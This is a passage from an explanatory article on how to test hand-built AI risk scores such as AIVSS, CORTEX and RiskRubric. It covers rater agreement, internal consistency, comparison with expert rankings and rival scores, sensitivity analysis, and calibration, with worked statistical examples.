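| User Interaction | Malicious link to a website | Required, 76% | 0.25 |
| User Interaction | Malicious code stored on a website | Required, 58% | 0.02 |
| Scope | Five different flaws | Unchanged, about 60% | 0.04 to 0.08 |

Raters were similarly divided on the intercepted connection and the Acrobat flaw, but the coefficient is much higher for the intercepted connection. This is because most of the disagreement about it was between Network and Adjacent, which are one step apart on the scale, whereas Network and Local are two steps apart.

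These disagreements can change a severity band. If an attacker with an ordinary user account can take full control of a system over the network, the CVSS 3.1 formula gives 8.8 (High) when Scope is Unchanged and 9.9 (Critical) when it is Changed. Wunder and colleagues chose inputs that they expected to cause problems, so their results don't describe CVSS as a whole. But the inputs they left out because they depend heavily on context, such as the amount of damage, may be no more consistent.

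Nine months later, 59 of the participants re-rated two of the flaws they had scored before. The severity band changed in 51 of the 118 repeat ratings, going up 27 times and down 24 times, and 68% of these participants changed at least one. Years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference to accuracy in the main study, though people who consulted the official documents while scoring were more accurate. When the researchers asked what the Availability input covers, a majority of 112 people wrongly included access to data, while 74 gave the documented answer, which is limited to the performance and operation of the affected component.

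AIVSS uses version 4.0 of CVSS, which replaces Scope with separate ratings for damage to other systems. Aviv and colleagues found much better agreement with AIVSS. Eight people from universities and companies rated 25 payment threats. All eight rated five of the threats, and four people rated each of the other 20. Raters filled in the CVSS inputs and agent factors, and the researchers calculated the bands from these. Pairs of raters got the same band 92.3% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure that allows for more than two raters, was 0.80, with a 95% interval from 0.52 to 0.98.

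A third measure, Gwet's AC2, was 0.98. But the researchers weighted both chance-corrected measures to give partial credit for near misses. With five bands, standard weights of this kind give raters one band apart 94% of full credit. That may be reasonable for a review queue, but a one-band difference can decide the outcome at a release gate.

The formula can also make raters agree on a band even when they disagree on the factors. In version 0.8 of AIVSS, any unmitigated flaw with a CVSS score of 9.0 or more is Critical whatever the agent factors are. For three of OWASP's ten worked cases, assessors could pick all ten factors at random and still agree on the band. Agreement alone doesn't show that a score is useful, since a score that called every system Critical would also have perfect agreement.

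In other cases a single factor decides the band. OWASP gave its online assistant the full rating for self-modification because the assistant updates its own goals. But OWASP's rubric limits that rating to agents that can alter tools, control flow or code, and gives 0.5 to agents that can change only their own prompts or settings. An assessor who chose 0.5 would get a final score of 6.7 (Medium) instead of 7.1 (High).

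Raters can also agree because they make the same mistake. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) used three AI models to rate the severity of other AI agents' actions. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.91, and each model matched the reference answer in more than 85% of cases. But all three rated some of the most serious attacks, all those that belonged at level 6, as level 4, because they identified the worst single action but missed that a later step had escalated it.

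Poor agreement is more informative, though its cause matters. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) had three experts rate AI answers about mental health. For the severity of potential harm, the reliability of a single rater was 0.186, meaning that under a fifth of the variation in ratings came from real differences between answers. If the rest is random error, the ratings cannot have a correlation above √0.186, or about 0.43, with any outcome. More raters would help, because the reliability of an average of k raters is:

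Rₖ = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

By this formula, averaging three experts' ratings raises the reliability from 0.186 to about 0.41, and reaching 0.80 would take 18 experts. But the experts' disagreements were systematic and reflected different clinical approaches. An average would be a compromise between those approaches and might be no closer to the truth.

### Agreement among components

Cronbach's alpha, which is a different measure from Krippendorff's, estimates how closely the items in a score move together:

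α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total)

Here k is the number of items. When items rise and fall together, their total varies far more than the items do separately, and alpha approaches 1.

Checking internal consistency is useful for a questionnaire about anxiety. Poor sleep, worry and a racing heart are all effects of anxiety, so someone who scores high on one should tend to score high on the others. An item that doesn't fit the pattern is probably measuring something else. Streiner (2003), in *Being Inconsistent About Consistency*, calls such a questionnaire a scale and contrasts it with an index, such as a measure of quality of life, whose items define what the total means. He calls these items causal indicators, following Bollen and Lennox (1991), and argues that the usual demand for internal consistency doesn't apply to them.

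Most composite risk scores are indexes in this sense, because their indicators are causes of danger. There is no reason to expect an agent with high autonomy to be able to switch identities as well. The ten agent factors in AIVSS show what happens if someone applies alpha anyway. Across OWASP's ten worked cases, the variances of the factors add up to 1.18, while the variance of their total is 1.06:

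α = 10/9 × (1 − 1.18/1.06) ≈ −0.13

Streiner's *Starting at the beginning* (2003) lists four myths about alpha, including the belief that it must lie between 0 and 1. A negative alpha would be disastrous for an anxiety questionnaire, but for AIVSS it mainly shows that different cases involve different dangers. In these ten cases, agents that can switch identities tend to have low ratings for self-modification (correlation −0.89). Dropping self-modification would raise alpha to 0.23, but agents that can rewrite their own code would still be just as dangerous.

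Streiner also calls it a myth that a higher alpha is always better. A designer could raise alpha by adding indicators for the number of tools, passwords and connected services, which would probably rise together, but the score would then count much the same danger three times.

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into the Epoch Capabilities Index by estimating the capability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark that together best fit the observed results. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, as one would expect if the results depended on a common ability. A benchmark on which stronger models did no better would therefore be suspect in that index, but an indicator unrelated to the others in a risk score may be the only one that detects a particular danger. Even in Epoch's index, agreement between benchmarks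 supports a claim about capability, not about harm.

### Agreement with experts

OWASP lists the ten core risks covered by AIVSS in descending order of "expert-assessed severity". Its ten example scores, one for each risk, follow a similar order. Spearman's correlation measures how similar two rankings are, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. If d is the difference between the two ranks of each risk, and n is the number of risks:

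ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

| Risk | Expert order | Example score | Score rank | d² | Survey order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool misuse | 1 | 9.9 | 2 | 1.00 | 5 |
| Access control violation | 2 | 9.7 | 3.5 | 2.25 | 1 |
| Cascading failures | 3 | 9.4 | 5 | 4.00 | 10 |
| Orchestration exploitation | 4 | 10.0 | 1 | 9.00 | 4 |
| Identity impersonation | 5 | 9.3 | 6 | 1.00 | 8 |
| Memory manipulation | 6 | 8.9 | 8 | 4.00 | 6 |
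| Critical systems interaction | 7 | 9.2 | 7 | 0.00 | 2 |
| Supply chain risk | 8 | 9.7 | 3.5 | 20.25 | 7 |
| Untraceability | 9 | 8.3 | 9 | 0.00 | 9 |
| Goal manipulation | 10 | 7.1 | 10 | 0.00 | 3 |

The squared differences add up to 41.5, so ρ = 1 − 249/990, or 0.75. This correlation is high, but little of it is due to the AIVSS equation. The CVSS scores alone have a correlation of 0.71 with the expert order, and the plain sum of the agent factors has one of 0.90. If the aim were to match these experts, OWASP would do better to add up the factors instead of using the equation.

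The result also depends on which scenarios OWASP chose. If its example of goal manipulation had involved an action with a CVSS score of 9.4 instead of 2.1, the same agent factors would have produced a final score of 9.8, and the correlation would have fallen to 0.38.

OWASP also surveyed its contributors in December 2025, and they ranked the risks very differently. The last column of the table shows the order in which the risks appear in OWASP's summary of the survey, though OWASP described some of them as close together. Goal manipulation is third in the survey and last in the main list, and the reverse is true of cascading failures. The survey order correlates at only 0.13 with the example scores and 0.09 with the main expert order. Someone validating AIVSS against expert opinion could therefore get a good or a poor result by choosing which experts to use.

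The contributors' average ratings also spanned only 31% of the available range. OWASP takes this as support for treating the risks as interdependent and combining many factors. But the averages would also be close together if the contributors disagreed and their high and low ratings cancelled out.

OWASP calls the survey an "external validation signal", but contributors to a project are not external to it. They have probably read the same incident reports and discussed the same scenarios, and may have absorbed the same ideas about what makes an agent dangerous. Averaging removes errors that differ from person to person and leaves the ones people share. If the errors of n experts have a correlation of r with one another, the average is only as accurate as that of this many independent experts:

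n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 29 experts and a correlation of 0.5, the answer is about two.

About 29 practitioners voted on another OWASP list, the 2026 Top 10 for applications built on large language models. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, compared the vote with 6,639 incident reports that AI models had sorted by type of risk. The two rankings had a weighted kappa of 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the agreement may have been no better than chance. Prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model reads) ranked first in the vote but twelfth in the incident data, and misinformation ranked thirteenth in the vote but second in the incident data.

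The experts could still be right, because they voted on importance, while the other ranking estimates how often incidents occur. Incidents may also be rare because companies defend well against a known danger, or because the danger is new. Lambros and Wilson, who help lead the Top 10 project, call the expert ranking robust because the results held up when they tried four AI classifiers. But those tests concern how accurately software sorted the reports, so they could not have produced evidence against the experts' votes.

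### Agreement with rival scores

Scores for software flaws are easier to compare because several systems score the same flaws. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) compares four of these systems on a reconstruction of the network involved in the 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid. The data contain 659 vulnerability records from 27 software products. CVSS measures technical severity. EPSS estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days, which the researchers extended to a year. SSVC uses a decision tree to recommend how urgently to act. IronMiner, a commercial system from Lockheed Martin, scores the threat of exploitation. Three of the six researchers work for the company.

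For 113 flaws scored in both CVSS 2 and CVSS 3, comparing averages would have been a misleading way to judge agreement between scores. CVSS 3 and IronMiner both averaged 7.55, but their rankings of the flaws were only moderately correlated. The exploitability part of CVSS averaged 8.26 in version 2 and 2.89 in version 3, yet the two versions' exploitability scores ranked the flaws similarly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86. Much of the gap in averages comes from the scales, since no flaw scored above 3.9 on the newer one.

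The yearly EPSS estimates and IronMiner had a correlation of 0.77. This is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent systems would be, because both are statistical models built from evidence of real attacks and may share gaps in that evidence. SSVC generally correlated weakly with the other systems. One likely reason is that 621 of the 659 records fell into its lowest category, so most records were tied.

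Hellsten and colleagues argue that the systems capture different aspects of risk, so they can disagree without any of them being wrong. A flaw could give an attacker complete control of a computer and still attract no attacks, so a high CVSS score and a low EPSS estimate would both be right. Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, drew a similar conclusion after finding kappas close to zero between CVSS and the other systems they tested.

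This defence works only if the people using the scores also treat them as measures of different things. A security team that can repair ten flaws this week needs one ranking, and two conflicting rankings cannot both be the best for preventing damage. Designers could also use this defence to explain away any disagreement, so they need to say beforehand what their score measures and which events would count against it.

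Combining the systems doesn't explain why their scores differ. Hellsten and colleagues propose a weighted sum of CVSS, EPSS and SSVC, which they describe as a heuristic and not a validated measure. Because EPSS runs only from 0 to 1, a change from no chance of attack to certainty would add only as much as one CVSS point if the weights were equal and the scores weren't rescaled. To find out whether the original scores are wrong or measure different things, researchers would have to compare each one with its own outcome, which is later attacks for EPSS and the damage from successful attacks for CVSS.

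## Sensitivity analysis

Sensitivity analysis measures how much a result changes when its inputs, weights or formula change. It needs no record of outcomes. The designers of a hand-built score will usually admit that they could have set a weight at 0.4 instead of 0.5, or rated an agent's autonomy 2 instead of 3. The analysis shows whether such a choice would alter a decision.

*Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) separates two tasks that modellers often confuse. An uncertainty analysis estimates how much the result could vary, given everything the modeller is unsure about. A sensitivity analysis then divides that variation among the inputs that cause it.

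### One input at a time, or all together

The most common method is to change one input at a time. The analyst sets every input to a baseline value, moves one up and down, records the effect, and returns that input to its baseline before changing the next. The results are easy to interpret because only one input has changed, but the method can miss inputs that matter only in combination.

Suppose an agent can do serious damage only if it both acts without supervision and can change company data. Let a be 1 if the agent has the first property and 0 if it doesn't, let b be the same for the second, and let the score be 100ab. If the baseline agent has neither property, adding either one alone leaves the score at 0, so an analyst who changes one input at a time would conclude that neither matters, even though adding both raises the score to 100.

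A global analysis varies all the inputs together across their whole ranges, often by drawing thousands of random combinations. A standard measure of each input's influence is the first-order Sobol index. For a score Y and an input xᵢ, it is:

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

E[Y | xᵢ] is the average score when xᵢ is fixed at one value and everything else varies. The numerator measures how much that average varies as xᵢ changes, and the denominator is the total variance of the score. The index is therefore the share of the variance that fixing xᵢ would remove on average.

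The four kinds of agent in the example score 0, 0, 0 and 100. If they are equally common, the variance of their scores is 1,875. The average score is 0 for supervised agents and 50 for unsupervised ones, and the variance of these two averages is 625. The index for a is therefore 625/1,875, or one third, and the index for b is the same. The remaining third of the variance comes from the interaction, which is the effect of changing both inputs beyond the sum of their separate effects.

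*How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* makes a geometric argument against the one-at-a-time method. It treats the possible inputs as a cube with the baseline at its centre. Moving one input at a time can reach the middle of each face but never a corner, where several inputs are extreme together. Every point tested lies within the sphere that just touches the faces. That sphere fills about half of the cube with three inputs, but only about 0.25% with ten. Saltelli and colleagues repeat the argument and conclude that, with ten inputs, the method leaves over 99.75% of the space unexplored. AIVSS has ten agent factors, and an agent with high ratings on most of them is near a corner.

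The choice of baseline doesn't matter for a plain weighted sum, because each input has the same effect whatever the others are. In AIVSS, however, agent factors can add several points to a mild flaw but almost nothing to a severe one. An analyst who took a severe flaw as the baseline would conclude that agent capabilities hardly affect the score.

Saltelli and colleagues suggest that modellers keep to the simpler method partly out of habit and partly because it is easy to explain. Another reason, which they take from the economist Edward Leamer, is that a proper global analysis may produce an embarrassingly wide range of results. Modellers may then be tempted to narrow the input ranges until the output looks acceptable. Readers of a sensitivity analysis should therefore check where the input ranges came from.

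### Why a weight is not an importance

People usually read a weight of 20% as meaning that an indicator accounts for a fifth of the result. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, show why this is wrong. For a weighted sum of inputs that are uncorrelated with one another, the first-order index of input i is:

Sᵢ = wᵢ²σᵢ² / Σ wⱼ²σⱼ²

Here wᵢ is the weight of indicator i and σᵢ² is its variance across the cases. If every case scores about the same on an indicator, that indicator has little influence on the ranking, however large its weight.

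Their example is a university dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work. If publications have a variance of 7 and the other two have a variance of 1, publications account for 7/9 of the variance in the total, or 78%. The other two account for 11% each. (The paper gives 1.6% for these, which doesn't agree with its own formula.)

The dean could rescale all three to have the same variance, but correlations could still make their influence unequal. If teaching and administration correlate at 0.7 with each other and not at all with publications, the index is 0.66 for each of them and 0.23 for publications. The indices now add up to more than 1 because correlated inputs share some of their influence. A lecturer could fairly complain that teaching counts almost three times as much as publications, even though the weights are equal.

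The researchers found similar gaps in published rankings. In the Times Higher Education Supplement's 2008 university ranking, the ratio of teachers to students had a weight of 20% but only about 9% of the influence, once the indices were scaled to add up to 1. The United Nations' 2009 Human Development Index gave school enrolment a weight of 11% and income per head a weight of 33%. Fixing enrolment would have reduced the variance of the index by 81%, and fixing income by 84%, because countries that did well on one indicator tended to do well on the others. Paruolo and colleagues call the weights in such cases "little more than cosmetic".

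Better weights cannot always solve this. The researchers looked for weights that would give each indicator in five indices its declared importance, and for four of the indices the only solution included negative weights.

A weight in a sum is a rate of exchange between indicators. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that such weights express how much of one indicator makes up for a loss on another. In CORTEX, the weights of 0.35 for U and 0.15 for residual risk mean that a fall of 0.07 in residual risk offsets a rise of 0.03 in U. Designers using this kind of formula are therefore asking the wrong question when they ask experts which indicators are most important.

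An indicator can be worth keeping even if it accounts for little of the variance, though. Suppose half of a 100-point score depends on whether a system can copy itself to other computers, which one system in 1,000 can do, and the other half depends on an indicator spread evenly from 0 to 1. The first indicator would account for only about 1% of the variance, but it would add 50 points to the score of the one system that most needs attention.

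### The variance of the CORTEX score

The same formula also applies to CORTEX, whose designers describe its weights as the relative influence of each part on the final score. The calculation below uses the 29 published values of U and assumes that each modifier is spread evenly over its default range. The variance of an even spread is its width squared divided by 12, which for the sensitivity of the setting, C, is 0.3²/12, or 0.0075.

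| Input | Weight | Range | Variance | Share of score variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likelihood and impact, U | 0.35 | 0 to 0.95 | 0.0725 | 91.9% |
| Regulatory oversight, G | 0.15 | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.0133 | 3.1% |
| Sensitivity of setting, C | 0.15 | 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.0075 | 1.7% |
| Residual risk, R | 0.15 | 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.0075 | 1.7% |
| Technical exposure, T | 0.10 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.0075 | 0.8% |
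| Openness of deployment, E | 0.10 | 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.0075 | 0.8% |

U has 35% of the weight but accounts for about 92% of the variance. The five modifiers have the other 65% of the weight but account for 8% of the variance, because their default ranges are narrow. Changing the weight of C from 0.15 to 0.20 rarely changes the order of two cases, so an organisation would do better to spend its time checking the likelihood and impact ratings than debating that weight.

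The 92% figure depends on which cases are compared and on the assumption that the modifiers vary independently. Among weaknesses in a single chatbot, the modifiers are constant, so U accounts for all of the variance. If an organisation compares the same weakness across deployments, U accounts for none of the variance, and regulatory oversight has the largest share at 38%.

It is also doubtful that the modifiers are independent. Muhammad and colleagues publish default values of the five modifiers for six types of system, from a sandboxed research model to facial recognition in public places, and these values tend to rise together. If each of the 29 weaknesses occurred once in each type of system, U's share would fall to 58% and the modifiers would account for the other 42%, mostly because they reinforce one another. An analyst who wants to know which inputs most affect the scores in a real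 organisation should therefore use that organisation's own cases.

### The CORTEX simulation

Muhammad and colleagues add a simulation to show how uncertain their scores are. They draw likelihood and impact randomly from within 10% of the assigned values, and draw each modifier from a bell curve around its default. They repeat this 1,000 times for each of ten weaknesses. The weakness "discriminatory outcomes" scores 0.770, and its simulated scores have a 90th percentile of 0.783 and a standard deviation of 0.011.

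The results vary little because the input ranges are narrow. A likelihood of 4 can vary only from 3.6 to 4.4, so it never reaches 3 or 5. But the ratings seem uncertain by at least a whole level, since some of them don't match the published rule. Raising the likelihood of reinforcement misalignment from 1 to 2 would add 0.087 to its score, almost six times the largest standard deviation in the simulation.

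The treatment of rare weaknesses is worse. Feedback loop abuse has a likelihood of 0, and 10% of 0 is 0, so its likelihood is the same in every draw. The simulation therefore treats this likelihood as the only one known exactly, even though the weakness has almost no track record.

The researchers present the 90th percentile as a way to identify "tail risk". It is the value that 90% of the simulated scores fall at or below, and those scores come from ranges that the designers chose. Doubling the spread of every input would raise the figure for discriminatory outcomes from 0.783 to about 0.80 without any change in the chatbots or their users. The 90th percentile isn't a 90% limit on harm, and it can't be compared with a record of incidents.

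The choice of weaknesses also leaves out the most useful result. The researchers simulated the top five on the scorecard and five from the bottom, and most of these ten score far from any band boundary. Six others score 0.705, just above the 0.70 minimum for High. Under the researchers' own distributions, each would fall into Moderate in nearly 40% of draws. An organisation that audits only High risks would find this much more useful than the 90th percentile for discriminatory outcomes.

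Some of the researchers' reported findings cannot have come from their formula. They write that lowering the residual risk of missing audit trails from 0.60 to 0.55 raised the score by 0.02 to 0.03, but the formula would lower it by 0.0075. They also describe prompt injection as especially sensitive to technical exposure and discrimination as especially sensitive to context. But the formula is a weighted sum, so raising a given modifier by 0.1 has the same effect on every weakness.

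Muhammad and colleagues acknowledge that they have not carried uncertainty about labels and subjective modifier values through the whole calculation. A stronger simulation would let each rating move by a whole level, use a wide range for weaknesses with few reports, and show how often each weakness changes band.

### Varying the formula

Random draws of the inputs leave the formula fixed, although the formula may be the most doubtful part. Researchers who build country indices have a more thorough test. In 2005, Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola proposed varying how an index is built as well as its data. Paruolo and colleagues describe this as a stress test in which the analyst varies the weights, the aggregation rule and the method for filling in missing values, and may also leave out whole indicators. If the analyst also varies how the indicators are scaled, the test can cover every main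 step of the calculation. Each country then gets a range of ranks instead of a single rank.

Reasonable aggregation rules can produce different winners from the same data. The OECD handbook gives an example with 21 indicators that each rank four countries. If the country with the most first places wins, the winner is country a, which comes first on eight indicators but last on the other 13. If countries get 3 points for each first place, 2 for each second, 1 for each third and 0 for each last, country b wins with 44 points and a gets only 24. If the countries are compared in pairs, country c wins because it beats each of the others on a majority of indicators.

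The invented company could run a small version of the stress test on its two agents. Two sets of autonomy labels and two sets of weights have already been tried. The company could also either add the weighted indicators or use a weighted geometric mean, which raises each indicator to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. These choices make eight versions of the score.

| Autonomy labels | Weights | Rule | Booking agent | Coding agent |
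| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Sum | 60.5 | 55.0 |
| 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Sum | 53.0 | 55.0 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | Sum | 58.5 | 64.0 |
| 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | Sum | 51.0 | 64.0 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Geometric mean | 59.2 | 31.6 |
| 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Geometric mean | 52.4 | 31.6 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | Geometric mean | 56.8 | 39.8 |
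| 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | Geometric mean | 50.3 | 39.8 |

The booking agent has the higher score in five versions and the coding agent in three. With the threshold at 60, the booking agent goes to review in one version and the coding agent in two. The original decision to review the booking agent and release the coding agent holds in only one of the eight.

The choices in the table also interact. Under the geometric mean, neither the labels nor the weights affect the order of the agents, so the rule determines whether the other two choices matter. An analyst who started from the first row and changed one choice at a time might overlook this, because changing only the rule does not reverse the order, while changing only the labels or only the weights does.

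These counts aren't probabilities, since they depend on which versions the analyst includes. The geometric mean may be a poor choice for risk because one reassuring indicator, such as the coding agent's low count of reported incidents, pulls down the score. If the geometric mean is excluded, the coding agent ranks higher in three of the four remaining versions. Analysts should therefore list the versions they consider defensible before they calculate any scores. Otherwise they could pick the versions that support the decision they prefer.

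### New weights for RiskRubric

The formulas behind published scores also change over time, which creates a natural test of this kind. RiskRubric, from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, rates AI models from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more trustworthy models, and gives them grades from A to F. In *RiskRubric*, Reavis (2025) presents the grades as a guide for security teams deciding which models developers may use. In *RiskRubric Updates*, Catteddu (2026) announced a second version that also covers AI agents and the servers that connect models to tools. The new version replaces the reputation pillar with one for excessive agency, which concerns whether a service stays within its intended limits, and makes the weights almost equal.

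The invented services below do not differ in their reputation or excessive agency scores, so any change in their order comes from the weights on the other factors.

| Pillar | Old weight | New weight | Service A | Service B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transparency | 15% | 16% | 60 | 85 |
| Reliability | 20% | 16% | 85 | 70 |
| Security | 25% | 20% | 85 | 75 |
| Privacy | 20% | 16% | 85 | 70 |
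| Safety | 15% | 16% | 60 | 85 |
| Reputation | 5% | 0% | 80 | 80 |
| Excessive agency | 0% | 16% | 80 | 80 |
| Old score | | | 77.25 | 76.25 |
| New score | | | 76.2 | 77.4 |

Service A ranks first under the old weights and Service B under the new ones. A company that required a score of at least 77 would have accepted only A before the weights changed and only B afterward, although neither service changed.

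This doesn't make either set of weights wrong. The two services are about one point apart, and a company could reasonably treat them as equal. For services that match on reputation and excessive agency, the new weights can change the gap by at most 15 points, and only if the services are at opposite extremes on every other pillar. A buyer choosing between two such services that score 90 and 60 could ignore the reweighting. The new pillar can have a larger effect, since a service that scores 50 points higher on excessive agency gains 8 points in the total.

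Catteddu writes that the updates make scores "more representative of real-world risk". The announcement's reasons for them are that agents have become more common, threats have changed, and the old reputation pillar mixed a vendor's history with its model's behaviour. These are sensible grounds for changing what the score covers, but they don't show that transparency and privacy deserve equal weights. The announcement also doesn't compare either version's scores with later incidents.

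Equal weights also favor some components over others, because components whose scores vary more have more influence on the composite. If most services scored between 90 and 95 on privacy and between 20 and 90 on transparency, spread evenly in both cases, transparency would account for 196 times as much of the composite's variance as privacy.

The new version also includes a confidence index based on how many independent testing systems contributed to a score. More testers can reveal errors in the pillar scores, but they all use the same methodology, so the index doesn't measure uncertainty about the weights. Minimum scores for individual pillars avoid this problem because they don't depend on the weights. Reavis, for example, describes security teams checking whether a model meets baseline thresholds for reliability and privacy.

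### Decisions that survive the designers' doubts

For a decision maker, the useful result of a sensitivity analysis is a list of the cases whose treatment depends on the designers' doubtful choices. If an agent goes to review under every defensible version of a score, colleagues who disagree about the weights can still agree to review it. If the decision changes between versions, the Sobol indices show which input to investigate first. For example, if most of the variation in the score comes from the autonomy rating, having a second assessor rate autonomy will help more than discussing the weights further.

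A stable score can still be wrong, so stability can't replace a comparison with outcomes. Suppose an agent gets 0.05 on each of the company's three rescaled indicators. It scores 5 under any weights that add up to 1, whether the company adds the indicators or takes their geometric mean, so it always passes the gate. No change to the weights would reveal a danger that none of the indicators measures, such as dangerous knowledge.

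Fragility matters more to the decision, but only when a score is near a threshold. The booking agent's original score of 60.5 doesn't justify treating it differently from an agent that scores 59, because a small, equally defensible change to the scoring would reverse the decision. In a review queue, this does little harm, because two neighbouring cases swap places and a person still looks at both. At a release gate, one of them is released without review. The company could instead review every agent for which any defensible version of the score reaches 60, which would include both the booking agent and the coding agent.

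## Calibration: whether a score can be read as a probability

Suppose the invented company scores 2,000 deployments of its agents in January, does not act on the scores, and in December counts the deployments that had a serious incident. These figures are also invented.

| Group | Score | Deployments | With an incident | Rate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Below 40 | 1,200 | 6 | 0.5% | 0.2% to 1.1% |
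| Medium | 40 to 59 | 600 | 12 | 2.0% | 1.1% to 3.5% |
| High | 60 or more | 200 | 14 | 7.0% | 4.2% to 11.4% |
| All | | 2,000 | 32 | 1.6% | 1.1% to 2.2% |

The company can now estimate that a deployment scoring 60 or more has about a 7% chance of a serious incident within a year. The estimate is rough because 14 incidents in 200 deployments are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 11%.

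The score also ranks the deployments fairly well. Pairing each of the 32 deployments that had an incident with each of the 1,968 that didn't makes 62,976 pairs. In 39,276 of them, the deployment with the incident was in the higher group. In another 16,824, both were in the same group, and each tie counts as half. The c statistic, also called the area under the curve or AUC, is therefore (39,276 + 8,412)/62,976, or 0.76.

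Suppose every deployment in a group has the same score: 20 for low, 50 for medium and 80 for high. The c statistic depends only on order, so it would stay at 0.76 under any transform that keeps the groups in order. But a reader who took the scores for percentages could expect very different numbers of incidents before and after the transform.

| Version of the score | Low | Medium | High | c statistic | Incidents expected if read as percentages |
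| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 20 | 50 | 80 | 0.76 | 700 |
| Squared, then divided by 100 | 4 | 25 | 64 | 0.76 | 326 |
| Divided by 10 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 0.76 | 70 |
| Observed rates | 0.5 | 2 | 7 | 0.76 | 32 |

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, make the same point with a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but doctors relying on the reduced probabilities would advise even women at extremely high risk against advanced surgery.

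### Measures of calibration

Suppose that before the year began, a panel of the company's engineers had estimated the chance of an incident at 1% for the low group, 5% for the medium group and 20% for the high group. Several measures describe how far these probabilities were from what happened.

**Calibration in the large** compares the average stated probability with the overall incident rate. The panel's figures imply 12, 30 and 40 incidents in the three groups, or 82 in total. The company had 32, so the ratio of observed to expected incidents is 0.39. Statisticians also report a calibration intercept, the single shift in the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), that would make the totals match. Here it is −1.02, equivalent to multiplying all the panel's odds by 0.36. A negative intercept means the probabilities were too high overall.

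**The calibration slope** measures whether the probabilities are too far apart or too close together. An analyst fits this equation to the outcomes, where q is the stated probability and p is the corrected one:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + b × ln(q/(1 − q))

The slope, b, is ideally 1. For the panel it is 0.84, so the stated probabilities were too far apart. The panel had put the odds of an incident about 25 times as high in the high group as in the low group, but the observed odds were 15 times as high.

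**A calibration curve** plots the observed rate against the stated probability. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. The panel's stated probabilities were 1%, 5% and 20%, and the observed rates were 0.5%, 2% and 7%, so all three points fall below the diagonal. With a finer scale, an analyst would usually fit a smooth curve to the individual cases, because grouping can hide errors that cancel out within a group. The curve is worth drawing even when the intercept and slope look good, because a model can still overstate some risks and understate others.

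**The Brier score** is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if there was an incident and 0 if there wasn't:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ(pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better, and 0 is perfect. The panel's Brier score is 0.0174. Giving every deployment the same 1.6% chance would have scored 0.0157, which is better, even though the c statistic would be only 0.5. Before correction, the disease-prediction models in *Cite What You Explore* (2026) also had worse Brier scores than a constant probability equal to the overall rate of each disease.

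Brier scores for rare outcomes are hard to interpret because they are all small. Even predicting the observed rates of 0.5%, 2% and 7% gives a score of 0.0154, only about 2% better than predicting the same probability for every case. The score is more useful for comparing two sets of probabilities on the same cases than for judging one set alone.

A score can do well on all these measures and still be badly wrong about particular kinds of agent. Suppose the high group contained 100 coding agents, 12 of which had incidents, and 100 booking agents, two of which did. A stated probability of 7% would be right for the group as a whole, but too low for coding agents and too high for booking agents. Strong calibration means that the probabilities are right for every combination of inputs, which Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) call a utopian goal in *Calibration*.

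### Recalibration

An analyst can correct badly calibrated probabilities without touching the indicators or weights. Logistic recalibration, which machine-learning researchers know as Platt scaling, uses the equation for the calibration slope. With the fitted values a = −1.42 and b = 0.84, it turns the panel's 1%, 5% and 20% into 0.5%, 2.0% and 7.0%. It also works on a raw score s that nobody has ever expressed as a probability:

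p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + bs)))

The method estimates only two numbers, so it can work with fairly little data. But it assumes that the log-odds of harm rise in a straight line with the score, which may not be true of hand-built scores. If harm were equally rare at every score up to 60 and then rose steeply, a logistic curve would fit poorly.

Isotonic regression assumes only that the risk never falls as the score rises. It fits the series of rising steps closest to the outcomes, and merges neighbouring groups when the lower-scoring group has the higher incident rate. Suppose the company splits its medium group in two and finds seven incidents in 300 deployments with scores in the 40s, but five in 300 with scores in the 50s. Isotonic regression would combine the two groups and give all 600 deployments a probability of 2%.

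Isotonic regression is flexible enough to overfit small samples. If two of the ten highest-scoring deployments happened to have incidents, it could assign those ten a risk of 20% on almost no evidence. *Labels in Extremes* (2024) therefore recommends Platt scaling when data are scarce and isotonic regression when they are plentiful.

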